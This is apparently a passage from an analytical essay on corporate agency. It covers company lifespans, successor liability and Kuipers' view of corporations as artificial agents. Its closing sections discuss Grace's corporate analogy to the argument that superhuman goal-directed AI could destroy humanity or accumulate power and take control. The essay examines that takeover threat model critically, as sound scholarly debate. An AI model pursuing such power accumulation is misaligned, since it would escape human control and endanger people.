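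The founder-led firm is the hardest to judge. On an ordinary day it has a model, an objective and a planner, and it is an economic actor by any standard. But an observer can't easily tell whether these parts belong to the firm or to its founder. Pettit has the same doubt about any group whose members simply follow one person's word. He says we might describe such a group as an individual agent who has persuaded others to act on his or her desires. The founder can change this by hiring a finance director, writing down how she prices a job and letting her managers overrule her. The firm's ratings would then rise over several years as it gradually became an agent.

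The university gets a "yes" in all three of the right-hand columns, but it plans loosely, so a health minister who wants it to train more doctors might do better to approach the medical school than the vice-chancellor. Adding up the ratings would make the market as much of an agent as the university and the state, because all three total 4 if low counts as 0, middling as 1 and high as 2. Taking each institution's lowest rating instead avoids this.

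Pettit's verdict is a clear "yes" in exactly the rows where no part rates low. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the persistence criterion borrows from Pettit's account and the same examples shaped both. The two accounts differ more over animals. Pettit accepts that a hive of bees acts for discernible goals like a single agent, but distinguishes it from a human group, whose members knowingly go along with what the group requires. They needn't do so willingly, so a worker who takes a job to avoid starving still counts. The persistence criterion doesn't depend on how members come to play their parts, so a hive could rate as highly as a company.

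People seem to draw a similar line intuitively. *Corporate Identity* (Diamantis, 2022) describes research in which people distinguish task groups, such as orchestras, from loose associations, such as people at a bus stop. They tend to see task groups, of which corporations are a typical case, as unified agents. This research shows how people think about groups, but it isn't independent evidence of how groups work.

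### How long companies last

The imagined disturbance takes five years, and many companies don't last much longer than that. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales in a large financial database, and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them.

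One way to estimate company lifespans is to take only the companies that both appeared and disappeared during those 60 years. This gives a *half-life* (the time it takes for half of a group to disappear) of about seven years. But it underestimates how long companies live, because it leaves out every company still trading in 2009.

To include the survivors, Daepp and colleagues divided the number of deaths by the total number of years that all the companies had traded. If ten companies trade for 100 years between them and six die, for example, the death rate is 6% a year. The real data gave 5.8%. If the death rate $\lambda$ is the same at every age, the share of companies left after $t$ years is

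$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t},$$

and the half-life is $\ln 2 / \lambda$, or about 12 years. Two other methods, which didn't begin by assuming a constant death rate, put it between 10 and 11 years.

The death rate was roughly constant, apart from a safer period in the first few years. A company that had been listed for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been listed for ten. This was true across business sectors. Some researchers had expected young companies to be the most fragile because they lack experience and relationships. Others had expected old companies to be, because they accumulate rules and lose flexibility. Neither effect dominates in these data.

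British figures are similar. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 of 1,513 companies survived the 70 years from 1948. At a constant death rate, that implies a half-life of about 11 years. Listed companies have already had some success, so they may not be typical of new firms. *On the Mortality of Companies* examines start-ups, using data on more than 500,000 firms in each yearly group from 1994 onwards, and finds that they disappeared more slowly than firms did between 1947 and 1954.

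These rates may be unreliable for predicting very long lives. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies faced a death rate of about 10% a year, around 4,500 would last 100 years and none would last 200. With their 5.8% estimate, about 300,000 would last 100 years, about 900 would last 200, and only about three would last 300, so even the lower rate doesn't account for the oldest companies in Japan and Europe.

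### Mergers, bankruptcies and new names

These figures measure how long companies report sales, which may be quite different from how long they last as agents. In Daepp and colleagues' data, mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. If only bankruptcy and liquidation ended an agent, the half-life would be about 150 years instead of 12. But that isn't a good estimate either, because some acquisitions destroy an agent, and a company can lose its objective or its planner without leaving the stock market.

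Suppose a large airline buys a small one, closes its head office and moves all its flights into the large airline's pricing system. The small airline would no longer exist as an agent, even if its name stayed on the planes and the old company stayed on the register as a legal person. If the large airline instead dissolved the company but left its forecasters, schedulers and targets alone as a division, most of the agent would outlive the legal person as part of a bigger agent.

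Real cases are often mixed. The parent company of American Airlines filed for bankruptcy in 2011 and emerged two years later by merging with US Airways. American kept flying throughout, and its name eventually replaced US Airways'. But the chief executive of US Airways took charge of the combined company, so the name is a poor guide to which airline's planner survived. A new name alone changes little. When Andersen Consulting became Accenture in 2001, its consultants kept advising much the same clients.

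An agent may survive liquidation. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that supposedly dated from 578, went into liquidation in 2006. The Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets, and Kongo Gumi went on building temples as a subsidiary. An analyst would have to compare the company's decisions before and after the sale to find out how much of the old agent remained.

Courts usually need a yes-or-no answer, at least when a company has committed a crime. In the United States, a corporation that results from a merger or spin-off is liable for its predecessors' crimes. Diamantis objects in *Successor Identity* that this rule treats all reorganisations alike. French courts used to treat a company absorbed by another much like a defendant who had died. According to *French Supreme Court Reverses on Successor Liability* in Today's General Counsel, France's highest court abandoned this "anthropomorphic"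 approach in November 2020, partly because a merger can wind up a company without liquidating it. Prosecutors can now pursue the company that absorbed the offender.

Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, proposes a test that is closer to how companies work. Under this test, a company today is the same as a past offender if and only if it still has the trait that led to the crime, such as a culture of meeting sales quotas by any means. If a careful bank buys a crooked one and replaces its culture, the offender no longer exists. If the staff changes gradually, the offender usually still exists, because newcomers adapt to the rules and culture they find.

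Diamantis supports the test with an experiment about an imaginary school in Nazi Germany. People were more likely to say that it had become a different school if it gave up Nazi ideology for ordinary academic subjects than if it only changed its administrators. This is some evidence that people trace an institution's identity through its purpose and conduct. However, the test can give two answers about one company. A bank guilty of both fraud and money laundering might fix only the cause of the fraud. It would then count as a new bank in the fraud trial but as the old bank in the money laundering trial. This may be tolerable in criminal law, to which Diamantis limits his theory, but a depositor who wants her money back needs a single answer about whether this is still the bank that owes it to her.

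If companies A and B merge to form C, C can't be identical to both, because A and B weren't identical to each other. The persistence criterion avoids this puzzle because it doesn't require a verdict on identity. C can have most of A's model and most of B's planner without contradiction.

### Corporations as artificial agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) thinks that people who worry about intelligent robots have overlooked the artificial agents we already live with, including corporations. Kuipers uses the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, which says that an agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A corporation meets this definition because it perceives by reading sales reports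 and acts by signing contracts.

A thermostat also meets this definition, so meeting it proves little. But Kuipers adds that an *intelligent* agent must represent knowledge and draw inferences from it. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but he thinks most of it is in its members' minds and skills. It draws inferences through its business processes and by having members check one another's proposals against its goals. This is close to having a model, an objective and a planner. If Kuipers is right about where most of the knowledge is, though, turnover may damage a corporation's model more than one would expect from looking at its databases.

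Kuipers also treats corporate agency as a matter of degree. He considers the agency of a tiny corporation "effectively indistinguishable from that of its human creators", which fits the low ratings for the founder-led firm. A large corporation, by contrast, is a distinct agent from even its most powerful member. His evidence is that Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. (Strictly, Apple's board removed Jobs from his operating role and he resigned a few months later.)

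The episode shows that Jobs and Apple weren't the same agent, but not that Apple was an agent, because a few directors and managers could have defeated Jobs for reasons of their own. Kuipers replies that a company can make decisions through a political struggle among its managers, as a brain can through competition between neurons. That could be true of Apple, but only if the outcome of the struggle depended on the company's sales and aims, and not just on who had more allies.

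After Jobs left, Apple designed and sold computers without him for more than a decade, so it must have had a planner that didn't depend on him. But that planner didn't work very well, and Apple was in serious financial trouble by the time he returned in 1997. He then changed its plans considerably, cancelling most of its products.

Kuipers also claims that Darwinian selection naturally gives corporations a drive to survive, but selection can favour firms that, like the drinks machines, have no drives. He worries that corporations could come to dominate people as people dominate dairy cows, but thinks this is avoidable because companies can legally act as responsible members of society.

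### An argument that may prove too much

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to cast doubt on a well-known argument about AI. The argument's conclusion is that AI systems more capable than any human would probably cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Grace rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example economically, and a system that is somewhat goal-directed may be under pressure to become more consistently so.
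2. If corporations with superhuman abilities pursue goals, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Safe goals are hard to find and hard to instil. A goal like maximising revenue may work well for a time, until the corporation has enough influence to pursue it in ways that blatantly harm society.
3. A world full of goal-directed corporations with bad goals will probably turn out very badly, because they could either destroy humanity quickly or gradually take control by accumulating power and resources.

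One of the original reasons for the first premise concerns how engineers train AI systems and has no obvious equivalent for corporations. Grace doesn't think such gaps matter much. The word "superhuman" is easy to apply to corporations, because she uses it for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and large corporations already do many things no individual could.

Yet few people expect corporations to end the world. Grace accepts that they seek power and that their goals don't match humanity's, but thinks people and other organisations can keep the resulting problems under control. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about corporations, something must be missing from it. Corporations may be less dangerous because they consist of humans who can rein them in, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. In that case, Grace argues, the argument about AI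 needs to state these conditions and show that AI systems are different. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how catastrophe could be overwhelmingly likely.

Some of her critics have tried to supply the missing condition. They argue that people will keep building more capable AI systems until some can overpower humanity, whereas corporations have no clear way to become that powerful. A corporation contains only a small fraction of the world's people, its members only partly share its aims, and it loses a lot through poor coordination.

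This reply rests on an important difference, but anyone who gives it concedes much of Grace's point. It isn't enough for a system to be superhuman in her modest sense and have bad goals. We also need a reason to expect its power to keep growing. The reply also applies only to corporations made of people. Kuipers imagined a financial corporation with no human workers or even shareholders, and it might not face the same limits.

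Another objection is that governments are a better comparison. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and we should expect the greatest risks to come from the most powerful organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster to millions of people. But no government has ruled everyone or lasted for ever, so it's unclear whether their record supports the argument about AI or undermines it.

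This objection also makes the corporate record less reassuring. Companies have no nuclear weapons partly because governments wouldn't allow it, so their behaviour under government supervision is weak evidence of what they would do without it. The ratings for states and large companies are also similar. If those ratings are about right, states are more dangerous mainly because they are more powerful, and they are little or no better as agents.

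### How many corporations are goal-directed?

Grace's first premise is about *any given* corporation, and most corporations are small. In the United States, nearly 90% of firms with employees have fewer than 20. Imagine 100 corporations, of which 15 are shells, 70 depend on a founder and 15 could run without any particular person. If being goal-directed only requires a corporation to currently pursue some aim by making plans, 85 qualify and the premise looks true. If it also requires the corporation to keep its aim and go on planning after its leader leaves, at most 15 qualify and the premise is false. Both standards are reasonable, so whether a given corporation is "likely" to be goal-directed depends on how much persistence we require.

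The second premise requires something different again. Grace discusses *utility maximisers*, systems that always choose whatever best serves one consistent set of preferences. For many such preferences, a maximiser would have reason to take control of every resource it could use. But she points out that no real system maximises fully, and calls systems that pursue a goal less thoroughly *pseudo-agents*. Her example is a thermostat that gradually does more and more to keep a room at 68 degrees. It might start by controlling the windows as well as the heating, and end up buying research and building a mining empire.

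Persistence is separate from this sort of ambition. The monastery that has kept its rule for three centuries has a very persistent objective, but it has never tried to acquire the next valley. A speculative investment firm might pursue profit by every available means for 18 months and then collapse. So a corporation that rated high for all three parts wouldn't necessarily want to control everything. Evidence suggests that large firms are far from being maximisers, since even supermarket chains with detailed sales records forgo millions of dollars of profit.

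A graded answer therefore weakens the argument that corporations will destroy the world, because most corporations aren't goal-directed in the way that would make them so dangerous. But it also weakens Grace's comparison, because if corporations are fairly safe only because they plan crudely and their aims shift with their leaders and owners, we can learn little from their record about an AI system with a steadier objective and a much better planner. Grace could reply that anyone who predicts catastrophe from AI should first show that AI systems will be like this. That seems fair, because the premise that a system is "goal-directed" leaves open how persistent its goal is and how far it will go to achieve it.
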